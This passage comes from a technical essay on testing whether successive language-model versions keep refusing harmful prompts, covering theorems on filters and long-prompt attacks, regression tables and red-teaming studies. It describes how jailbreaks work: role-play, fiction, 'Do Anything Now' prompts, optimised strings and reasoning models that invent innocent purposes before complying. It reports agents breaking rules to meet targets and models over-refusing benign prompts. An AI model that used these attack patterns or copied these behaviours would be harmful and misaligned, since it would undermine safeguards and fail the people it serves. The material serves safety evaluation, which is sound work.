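The paper tests this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers arranged prompts on a grid according to how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how strongly they invoked authority. They filled 82 cells, of which 66 scored above 0.5. Then they simulated a smooth filter and correctly predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe. But they had designed this filter to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the score fell, so it was not designed to reduce the score by much. The test confirms the inequality, which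 the proof already guaranteed, but gives little evidence of what a good filter could achieve.

The theorem doesn't apply to discontinuous filters, and these did much better in simulation. When the filter could move each unsafe cell by only one grid step, 55 cells stayed unsafe, but none did when it could move each unsafe cell by up to eight.

### Gaps between prompts

Text consists of separate strings, with nothing between them. Suppose there are only two prompts, a safe one scoring 0 and an unsafe one scoring 1. A filter can leave the safe prompt unchanged and replace the unsafe prompt with the safe one. This filter is continuous, useful and complete, because no sequence of safe prompts approaches an unsafe one.

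Bhatt and colleagues try to bridge such gaps by extending the observed scores to a continuous function on a connected space. For any such extension, a continuous filter on the larger space must leave some threshold-level point unchanged. But that point may not correspond to any text. It may lie between token embeddings, for example, where a user who can only type cannot reach it.

They also prove a result for finite sets that doesn't require continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. When the filter replaces an unsafe prompt u with a safe prompt v, it also leaves v unchanged, so both come out as v. The result allows complete protection. Its only consequence is that the model receives the same prompt in both cases, so any record of attempted attacks has to be made before filtering.

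The paper excludes safety training, hard blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, and filters on the model's output. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a guardrail like Sangfor's, which can block a prompt outright. Safety training changes the scores, and if it brings every prompt below the threshold, the theorem no longer applies. In the paper's data, GPT-5 mini never scored above 0.5, so the theorem doesn't imply any failure at that threshold. If later versions still have prompts above the threshold, a continuous filter can't fix them all without changing some safe prompts, but further training might.

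### Bringing out rare behaviour with longer prompts

The theorem most relevant to safety training comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here P gives the probability of every sequence of sentences, and α is the weight of the badly behaved component $P_-$ before the model has read anything. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1, very bad, to +1, very good. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

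- α is greater than 0.
- The bad component stays bad after every prompt: its expected score never exceeds some negative number γ.
- The components remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences written by $P_-$, the next one favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

The proof treats reading a prompt as gathering evidence about which component is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad component after a prompt s are

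$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If s consists of sentences typical of $P_-$, each one multiplies these odds by about $e^\beta$ or more. After enough of them, the model behaves almost exactly like $P_-$. For any margin η above 0, there is a prompt that brings the expected score below γ + η, and the number of sentences it needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta} + \ln 4\right)$$

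The length depends only on the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component much rarer adds few sentences. For η = 0.01, rounded up to whole sentences, the bound gives:

| Weight α of the bad component | Sentences if β = 5 | Sentences if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^−9 | 6 | 2 |
| 10^−18 | 10 | 3 |
| 10^−100 | 48 | 12 |

Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Llama models range from 5 to 20 for β and from about 10^−8 to 10^−13 for α.

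Other defences also add relatively little to the length of the attack. If the developer puts instructions to behave well in front of every prompt, the attacker needs extra text in proportion to the length of the instructions. In the paper's main experiment, this was about 1.5 extra sentences per sentence of instructions. If the system generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs at most ln(1,000)/β more sentences, or about 1.4 if β is 5. In a conversation, the model's own refusals are evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a single prompt.

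### What this means for a sequence of versions

Suppose safety training halves α in each round and leaves both components unchanged. If the good component gives every prompt positive probability, the odds in favour of the bad component fall towards 0 for any fixed prompt. If the good component also never gives harmful answers, the failure probability of each prompt tends to 0, which is pointwise convergence.

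But on every version, a long enough prompt can bring the bad component back. If that component always gives harmful answers, $w_n$ stays at 1. With β = 5, each halving of α adds about 0.14 sentences to the bound, so 100 rounds of training that each halve α add only about 14 sentences. The pattern is the same as in growing disguise, with extra sentences in place of layers, and it follows from a plausible model of how prompts influence behaviour. Under these assumptions, Wolf and colleagues' theorem does limit every version.

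A maximum prompt length could break the pattern, as the paper notes. If the window holds 50,000 sentences and β is 5, the bound stops guaranteeing a successful prompt once α falls below about 10^−108,570. If α starts at 10^−9 and halves each round, that would take about 361,000 rounds. Even then, the model might not be safe, because the formula gives a length sufficient for an attack, and shorter prompts might also work.

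According to the paper's abstract, the result holds "within the limits of this framework" for any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing. Those limits are important because a non-zero probability is not enough on its own. If a model writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time, regardless of the prompt or any earlier text, no prompt can raise that probability.

This model cannot be decomposed as the theorem requires. If it had a component of weight α that always wrote harmful sentences, a run of harmful sentences of any length would have probability at least α. In this model that probability is 10^−20 for ten sentences and 10^−200 for 100, and it keeps falling towards 0, so no positive α is small enough. The theorem therefore relies mainly on the assumption that the bad component stays bad whatever the preceding text. A model might not have such a component if it could return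 to refusing after writing one harmful sentence, or if it refused more firmly as suspicious text accumulated.

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. From the first few sentences, they estimated that about three sentences would change the original's behaviour, which was close to what they observed. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. These results support the Bayesian picture for that model and trait, but disagreeableness is very different from answering dangerous requests that developers specifically trained the model to refuse.

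### Later work on length and training

In the same experiments, the estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model, which had been trained on human preferences, than for the original pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If β rises fivefold, ln(1/α) must also rise roughly fivefold to keep the attacker's prompt from getting shorter.

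*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves by a different route that jailbreaks can exist after preference training. It keeps the harmful content of a prompt fixed and lets the attacker change the surrounding query. The proof puts an upper bound on the share of possible outputs that the attacker cannot reach this way. The result also depends on assumptions about the model, including that it responds meaningfully to the prompt's content.

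Training on short attacks might also help against longer ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports this effect, based on experiments and a mathematical analysis of a simplified model that learns regression problems from examples in its prompt. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, such training would have to do more than reduce α, because an attacker could offset a smaller α with a few more sentences. The training might weaken the bad component's influence on the model after long prompts, or remove that component.

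### How usefulness limits a model

Of the three theorems, only the one by Wolf and colleagues sets a limit that applies to successive safety-trained versions, and only as long as its assumptions hold. Those assumptions exclude a model that refuses everything, because such a model has no bad component. Usefulness is not one of the assumptions, but it may be connected to them, because it may be harder to train a model to stop imitating harmful writers if it can imitate many kinds of writers, as users often want.

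*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) studies models that process trusted instructions and untrusted text through the same internal pathway. It requires decisions such as refusals to be the same for any two inputs with the same meaning, and argues that finite training cannot guarantee this across infinitely many ways of encoding a text. A model that always refuses meets the requirement, so the argument also assumes that untrusted text influences the decision, as it does in any useful chatbot.

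Their requirement is also stricter than worst-case robustness. If a model refuses one wording of a harmful request 99.99% of the time and another 99.98%, it violates the requirement, even though both failure probabilities are below a tolerance of 0.001. The lack of a guarantee also does not prove that a harmful answer exists. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that enforce a separation, for example by leaving decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

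Usefulness does impose a simple limit if the model is smooth. Suppose that the probability of answering a prompt has Lipschitz constant L, that any answer to a harmful prompt is harmful, and that a harmful prompt x and a harmless prompt y are a distance d apart. Let $r_n(y)$ be the probability that version n refuses y. Then

$$f_n(x) + r_n(y) \ge 1 - L\,d$$

With L = 1 and d = 0.2, the two error probabilities add up to at least 80%. Every version must therefore answer the harmful prompt at least 40% of the time or refuse the harmless one at least 40% of the time. More training can't change this as long as L and d stay the same.

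The developer can still reduce the failure probability to 0 on every harmful prompt by accepting more over-refusal. With L = 1, the model could then answer a harmless prompt 99% of the time only if that prompt were at least 0.99 away from every harmful one. With a larger L, the model could answer harmless prompts much closer to harmful ones at the same rate, but certifying it with a grid of test prompts would take many more tests.

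## Checking that a refused prompt stays refused in later versions

Dini's theorem applies only if there are no regressions, and N(x) is finite only if, from some version on, every version refuses x. To look for regressions, a developer has to follow individual prompts from version to version instead of comparing totals.

### The version table

A version table has one row for each prompt and one column for each version. The developer sends every prompt to every version many times and enters the number of harmful answers. These four invented rows have 300 answers in each cell and use a tolerance of 1%:

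| Prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Lowest possible N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 300 | 188 | 57 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table must include prompts that the first version already refused, because later versions may answer some of them. Versions 1 and 2 never failed on B in 300 tries, but version 3 did, so N(B) is at least 4. The last column can only give lower bounds on N(x). If version 6 answered any of these prompts more than 1% of the time, N(x) for that prompt would be at least 7.

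The table also needs rows for harmless prompts, since a developer could avoid all regressions by making the model refuse everything. The answers are worth keeping too, because they may be impossible to collect again. While the test in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) was being designed, the Gemini models available through Google's service changed twice, and earlier versions became unavailable.

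### The same settings and the same grader

A change in test conditions can look like a change in the model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several reasonable settings. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of prompts with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and on 47% without one. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, found that small changes to the prompt format also changed attack success rates significantly.

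Changing the system prompt affects refusal rates much more in some models than in others. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested five models on requests for help with biological research, using four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

The developer should therefore keep the system prompt, temperature and other settings the same for every column. If the product gets a new system prompt, it needs a second set of tests, because users will use the model with that prompt. The developer should also note any filter outside the model. Weidener and colleagues sent 15 plainly harmful requests to four Claude models, five times each, and got a refusal every time. But all the refusals came from a content filter, so the test doesn't show whether the models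 themselves would have refused.

The grader has to stay the same as well. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), Mitra used a search program to evolve attacks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The first edition of the paper counted an attack as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. The second also required the answer to be harmful:

| What counts as success | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
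|---|---|---|
| Any answer that isn't a refusal | 45.5% | 68.7% |
| Only harmful answers | 19.0% | 33.7% |

Someone who graded Gemma 2 by the first criterion and Gemma 3 by the second would report a fall from 45.5% to 33.7%, even though Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 by either criterion. Whenever the grader changes, the developer must regrade the stored answers of all earlier versions before comparing them with new ones.

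### How a rising refusal rate hides regressions

In the invented record of 1,000 prompts, the number of refused prompts rises from 900 on version 2 to 970 on version 3. The gain of 70 could be 70 fixes and no regressions. It could also be 100 fixes and 30 regressions, if version 2 refused all 30 prompts that version 3 answers.

| Update | Net gain in refused prompts | Most regressions possible |
|---|---|---|
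| Version 1 to 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Version 2 to 3 | 70 | 30 |
| Version 3 to 4 | 25 | 5 |
| Version 4 to 5 | 5 | 0 |

The record therefore leaves room for up to 135 regressions, although the refusal rate rises every time.

Ordinary model updates often turn right answers into wrong ones. Researchers call this a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five pairs of successive open models, in which the newer model was 4 to 20 points more accurate on average. On one programming test, the older models solved 121 to 296 problems, and each successor failed 17 to 40 of the problems its predecessor had solved. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the overall improvement was smaller. Both papers tested ability, and refusals may behave differently.

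Some apparent regressions are due to chance. If both versions fail to refuse a prompt 10% of the time, comparing one answer from each will show a regression 9% of the time and a fix 9% of the time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each model the same 2,000 exam questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but Cacioli classified 11.0% of questions as reliably better and 10.3% as reliably worse. Comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of these changes.

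Cacioli's cutoff for Llama was low enough to count a change of two answers in ten. For a question that a model gets right half the time, chance alone produces a change that large about half the time, so some of the changes are probably noise. The changes between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 are harder to attribute to chance, because the median size of a change in either direction was nine answers in ten. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but Qwen 3 did worse on 12.7% of questions.

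McNemar's test ignores prompts with the same result on both versions and checks whether the rest changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. Weidener and colleagues applied it to 141 biology prompts, with five responses per prompt. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three responses changed to refusals and three changed the other way. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 changed to refusals and one changed the other way.

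The second update had almost no regressions, but it mostly added over-refusal. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused in most trials, 21 were benign, and its refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. All three versions refused the riskiest group of prompts every time.

McNemar's test also can't rule out regressions. An update with 30 fixes and five regressions would count as a significant improvement, but one real regression is enough to violate the monotonicity condition in Dini's theorem.

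### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the developer sends each of the 1,000 prompts to version 5 ten times and gets no harmful answers. If a particular prompt had a failure probability of 26%, ten harmless answers in a row would occur slightly less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on its failure probability is therefore about 26%. In general, after k answers with no failure, the limit is

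$$1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

The same formula limits the average failure rate across the list, with k as the total number of answers:

| Clean answers per prompt | Limit for any one prompt | Clean answers in total | Limit for the average over 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1% | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2,995,000 | 0.0001% |

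With ten answers per prompt, the developer can report with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below 0.03%. But if one prompt failed 26% of the time and the other 999 never failed, the average would be only 0.026%. The average would also stay within the limit if thirty prompts each failed 1% of the time and the rest never failed.

Real tests show a similar gap between average refusal rates and results on individual prompts. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of slightly altered prompts, but they failed to refuse at least one altered version of about a third of the original prompts. The table therefore needs a separate row for each altered version.

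Being 95% confident about many prompts at once takes more tests of each prompt than being 95% confident about one. If a developer chooses a single prompt in advance, 299 answers with no failures are enough for 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%. To be 95% confident that this is true of all 1,000 prompts, the developer needs 986 answers to each, again with no failures.

Repeated answers to the same prompts don't tell us much about other prompts. For the 75 refusals out of 75 by each Claude model, Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100%, which treats all the answers as independent. They came from only 15 prompts. If we want to know what share of similar prompts the model refuses every time, 15 successes leave room for a failure share of up to 21.8%. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in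 Autonomous AI Agents*, made this correction. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but there were only 40 scenarios, so they give an upper limit of 8.81%. (Both of these limits come from two-sided intervals, which are slightly wider than the one-sided limits in the table.)

Success rates in the middle of the scale are uncertain too. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Most public sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some evaluations use as few as 40. Testing both versions on the same prompts removes some of the uncertainty from the comparison, because both get the same mix of easy and hard prompts.

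Small regressions also violate Dini's condition, but detecting them takes a very large number of answers. The developer would need about 18,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% on one prompt, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. For 1,000 prompts, that is 18.5 million answers per version.

### When the grader is wrong

All these limits hold only if the grader recognises every harmful answer. If it misses half of them, 300 clean labels limit a prompt's failure probability to about 2% instead of 1%. If the grader wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, a developer who tests 1,000 prompts that never fail, with 300 answers each, would see about 300 false failures spread over about 259 prompts.

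Mitra had a larger model recheck 46 answers that the original grader had labelled harmful. The larger model agreed on 34 of them (74%), including 18 of 21 cybercrime answers but only 5 of 10 copyright answers. Almost all the rechecked answers already had high harm scores, so we can learn little from this audit about how many harmful answers the grader missed.

To find failures the grader missed, people need to read a random sample of the answers it labelled harmless. When a prompt appears to have regressed, the developer should collect fresh answers to it and have someone read them, because many of the prompts that look worst in a large table will look that way only by chance.

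### Refusals lost in later training

Training on data with no harmful content can undo many refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested open models before and after other developers had trained them to reason about mathematics, science or code. On 313 undisguised harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. So at least 55% of the requests must have regressed, even if the reasoning models also failed on every request that the original models had failed on.

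The models could still recognize harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of them unsafe when asked to classify them. But when responding to the same requests, they often gave the user a made-up innocent purpose in their written reasoning, such as security testing, and then complied. Adding as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to one model's training raised its refusal rate above 95%. This is encouraging for developers who check whether refusals persist, but one round of unrelated training can still end a long run of them.

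In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in succession (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions), trying all six possible orders. Without safety examples in the training, both models gave harmful answers more often at the end than before. Much of the variation came after the final task, so a developer who tested only after the first or second task could have missed it.

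### Comparisons of successive releases

A commercial release usually changes a model much more than one round of safety training does. It still counts for N(x), because N(x) requires every later version to refuse the prompt, whatever caused the change.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four commercial models and later to their successors. Half the prompts included images, and people rated how harmful the answers were.

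| Older and newer model | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The GPT total combines a fall in attack success on text prompts, from 30% to 26%, with a rise on prompts with images, from 9% to 27%. The raters changed between the two phases, from 17 people to 12, so stricter or more lenient rating could explain part of the difference. That alone can't easily explain why two families got worse and two got better. The paper's text also gives lower figures for the older GPT and Claude models than its table does, which would make the rise in attack success larger for both families.

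Mitra's test without evolved attacks sent the same 400 harmful prompts to each Gemma generation once. The four generations gave harmful answers to 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% of the prompts, respectively. About 24 more prompts got harmful answers from the third generation than from the second, so at least that many appeared to regress. A developer who compared only the first and last generations would see a small improvement and miss the regressions in between.

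Li and colleagues tested old and new models from nine families on the same 40 scenarios, in which an AI agent could meet a performance target by breaking rules. Rule-breaking increased in four families and decreased in five. Only two increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT, were clearly larger than sampling noise. Following rules under pressure to meet a target is a different skill from refusing harmful requests, but this is another case where a newer model did not keep its predecessor's good behaviour.

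Some model families have been more stable. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 on ToxiGen, a test of hateful content about demographic groups. At most about 0.12% of the test prompts could therefore have regressed in any one update. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, the third version of Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted to persuade people to commit certain violent crimes about 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions.

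Regressions are therefore common enough that a developer cannot assume the no-regression condition, although they don't happen in every update or on every test.

### Will the next version still refuse?

No finite table can establish N(x), because the definition covers all later versions. One might still estimate the chance of a regression from past updates. The invented record contains 3,565 cases (700 + 900 + 970 + 995) in which a version refused a prompt and the next version's result is also recorded. Suppose the detailed table shows no regressions among them. If the cases were independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a regression would be 0.08% per prompt and update.

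Results on different prompts are not independent, because one update changes the model's behaviour on all prompts at once. The reasoning training that Yong and Bach studied affected hundreds of prompts together. To estimate how often an update causes such a collapse, we have to count updates rather than prompts, and the record contains only four. None of the four caused a collapse, which gives a 95% upper limit of 53% on the chance that the next update will. This limit assumes that future updates resemble past ones, but a developer may add a new kind of training at any time.

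The developer can lower the 53% limit only by testing more updates, or with a good reason to think that the next one will be similar to those already tested. Testing more prompts on the same updates won't lower it. At one update per month, bringing the limit down to 5% would take almost five years without a collapse.

### Limiting regressions during an update

Developers can also train new versions to stay close to old ones where the old ones were right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that starts by requiring the rate of negative flips to be zero or below a set limit, then replaces that requirement with a term in the training objective that rewards agreement with the old model (distillation). This makes training practical but removes the guarantee. *FlipGuard* (2024) applies a constraint against regressions to preference training.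 *MUSCLE* trains an add-on that reduced negative flips by up to 40%, according to Cacioli.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of preserving refusals during their three harmless tasks. Both mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task, 350 of them harmful requests and 150 harmless ones. One method trained directly on the correct responses. The other trained the model to reproduce the original model's token probabilities on those examples. For Mistral, the average changes from the original model were:

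| Method | Harmful answers to 240 harmful requests | Refusals of 500 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training on correct responses | down 51.1 points | up 53.4 points |
| Matching the original model | down 5.4 points | up 5.1 points |

Matching the original model is closer to preventing regressions, but it also tends to preserve that model's failures, and Mistral originally gave harmful answers to more than half of these requests. Neither average rules out regressions on individual prompts.

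Another option is to keep old versions running. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk of a negative flip back to the old model, which gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe. For refusals, the developer can use a simpler rule: refuse a prompt if any version so far refuses it. If each version either refuses a harmful prompt or gives a harmful answer, and the versions respond independently, the combined system fails with probability

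$$f_1(x)\,f_2(x)\cdots f_n(x)$$

Adding a version multiplies this by a number no greater than 1, so no harmful prompt can regress. The rule completely solves the moving hole, because version 1 answers only prompt 1 and version 2 answers only prompt 2, so together they refuse everything. The rule doesn't help with growing disguise, which had no regressions. The developer would also have to run every old version on every prompt, and the combined system would inherit all their over-refusals. If Claude Opus 4.7 were one of the versions, the system would refuse at least 76.6% of the benign biology prompts, however much later versions improved.

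## Testing whether a fix covers prompts nobody has tried

When a developer trains on a jailbreak, the fix may cover one prompt or a great many, and this largely decides how many rounds the developer needs. Suppose there are 500 kinds of attack, each works on 1,000 harmful topics, and each combination has 1,000 possible wordings. That makes 500 million prompts. If every round finds one working prompt and all fixes last, the number of rounds depends on how far each fix reaches:

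| What one fix covers | Most rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt itself | 500 million |
| All wordings of that attack on that topic | 500,000 |
| All topics under that kind of attack | 500 |
| Some other kinds of attack too | Fewer than 500 |

Mistake bounds for ideal learners cannot settle which row applies to fine-tuning, so developers have to test it.

### Three held-out sets

Suppose testers find that a model will help with fraud if the request asks for a scene in a play, and the developer trains on 50 prompts of this type. To see how far the fix reaches, the developer should set aside three groups of harmful prompts before training:

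- New wordings: other requests for scenes about the same frauds.
- New topics: requests for scenes about weapons or stalking, if no training prompt combined those topics with a play.
- New kinds of attack: disguises that have nothing to do with plays or fiction.

The developer should test the old version on the same prompts. Suppose the old version answered 200 of the 1,000 prompts in the last group, and the new version answers 150 of those and no others. The refusal rate has risen from 80% to 85%, and the fix has worked on a quarter of the old version's failures. The old version already refused the other 800 prompts, so they can reveal regressions but not whether the fix carried over.

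The test also needs harmless prompts, including harmless requests for scenes in plays, to reveal over-refusal. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal representations while training it to behave well, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. But on a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

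When a developer tests whether a fix carries over to new kinds of attack, the sample size is the number of kinds held out, however many prompts each one has. If the fix works on all ten held-out kinds, the share of kinds it misses could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the ten are a random sample of future kinds, but attackers keep looking until they find one that works.

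Fixed prompts are therefore not enough in any of the three sets. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) let software adapt the instructions given to Qwen 3 8B, and the average danger score of its answers rose from 0.09 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People may also disagree about which attacks are of the same kind. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) presents a design that avoids this question by using the model's own embeddings to measure how far each test prompt is from the training examples. The design selects 47 prompts with many close neighbours from a collection of more than 80,000 and tests three open models on 2,999 others at various distances. If refusals became steadily rarer with distance, a developer could estimate how densely training examples need to cover the embedding space, but an attacker could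 still choose prompts far from all of those examples.

### Four rounds of automated red-teaming

In *MART*, an early experiment at Meta, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had one language model attack another over repeated rounds. They wrote about 2,400 harmful prompts, kept roughly 700 for testing and gave the rest to the attacker as starting examples. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts resembling those that had worked before. The researchers then trained the target, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

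The table gives the share of prompts that got an unsafe answer:

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own held-out prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Harmful prompts collected by Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New attacks written in that round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The researchers' test prompts came from the same categories and attack styles as the training prompts, so they mostly tested new wordings. Anthropic's prompts came from a different source, and progress on them had almost stopped by the end. The fourth round removed 18% of the remaining failures on the researchers' prompts but only 5% on Anthropic's.

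In round 2, the attacker succeeded slightly more often than in round 1, although the target had improved on both fixed sets. A developer who looked only at the fixed sets would have missed the increase. The later fall to 10.2% could mean that the target became more robust or that the attacker stopped finding new kinds of attack. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds partly because the attacker was no longer finding enough successful prompts to train on. They suspected that further progress would need other attack methods or human testers.

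They also trained on a very different kind of attack, strings of characters that a program optimises to make a model comply. This brought only a modest improvement on prompts in ordinary language, so the fix carried over poorly to another kind of attack.

Some of the measured improvement came from the grader. Ge and colleagues scored the tests with the same model that had selected the training answers. By that model's scores, the rate of unsafe answers on the researchers' own prompts fell from 31.4% before training to 4.8% after four rounds, a drop of 85%. By human ratings, it fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of about half. Helpfulness scores fell by 3 to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on one set of ordinary questions and barely changed on another. Ordinary questions are unlikely to reveal whether a model refuses harmless prompts that look harmful.

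### What remains after the easy attacks are fixed

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with a harder target, an open model that other researchers had already trained to resist jailbreaks. Their attacker began with strategies extracted from ten research papers, then analyzed its failed attacks and proposed new strategies. The researchers trained the defender on the attacks that worked. They divided their tests much as above, into attacks seen in training, new prompts the attacker wrote for requests held out from training, and five attack methods that neither model had started from.

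The first-round attacker succeeded on 73% of requests against the original defender, but only 7% after two rounds. For its new prompts, the attacker had eight attempts at each of 100 requests, and one success was enough for the request to count. This makes the measure stricter for the defender than a success rate per attempt.

The kinds of attack that still worked had changed. Fictional scenarios and role-playing made up about 25% of successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second. Abstract technical language (about 24%) and indirect questions (about 22%) became the largest groups. These are shares of the successes, so a larger share doesn't mean that a strategy became more effective. But the fix for one kind of attack left others working, and the attacker found them within one more round.

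To limit over-refusal, Wang and colleagues added a public set of harmless but suspicious-looking questions to the defender's training data. This is a sensible precaution, but results on those questions no longer show whether the model treats unfamiliar harmless prompts well.

### Self-play and its guarantee

In self-play, an attacker and a defender train at the same time, so the attacks change as the defences do. In the version by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both roles. It rewrites harmful and harmless requests as the attacker, and as the defender it loses points for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

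Liu and colleagues prove that a defender who reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, gives a safe response to every prompt. In the game they analyse, whatever one player gains the other loses. The defender's reward is negative for an unsafe answer and zero for a plain refusal. The argument has two steps:

1. The defender could get zero by refusing everything. Since no change of strategy would help the defender at equilibrium, its expected reward is already at least zero.
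2. The attacker could switch to sending any single prompt every time. Since this would not help the attacker either, the defender's reward on that prompt must also be at least zero.

This is a uniform guarantee, but it has several weaknesses. If the defender samples its answers at random, only the average reward on each prompt has to be at least zero, so good answers could offset some harmful ones. "Safe" means that the reward model scores the answer as safe. The actual training also rewards other things, such as correct formatting, so it differs slightly from the game in the proof. Most importantly, an attacker in training can exploit a working prompt only after finding it. To use the theorem, a developer would have to show that no better attack exists, which is as hard as the original problem.

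The measured results are well short of an equilibrium. For Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks. Both methods included extra training on ordinary conversations:

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with disguises | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
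| Harmful answers, "Do Anything Now" prompts | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Refusals of disguised harmless prompts | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Self-play did better on the first two tests and about equally well on the third, with slightly more over-refusal. Its training requests came from the undisguised part of WildJailbreak, so the first test is probably closer to a test of new disguises for familiar topics than of entirely new prompts. Even on that test, more than a third of the prompts worked.

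Liu and colleagues then ran three automated attack methods against the same model. The success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for a method that repeatedly refines one prompt, from 17.0% to 10.5% for an optimisation-based method, and from 76% to 66% for a method that plans a whole conversation. Training therefore also reduced the success of other kinds of attack, but it removed 13% to 51% of the successes, and the most effective attack had the smallest reduction.

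Self-play may do better partly because its training attacks are more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### Self-play in successive GPT models

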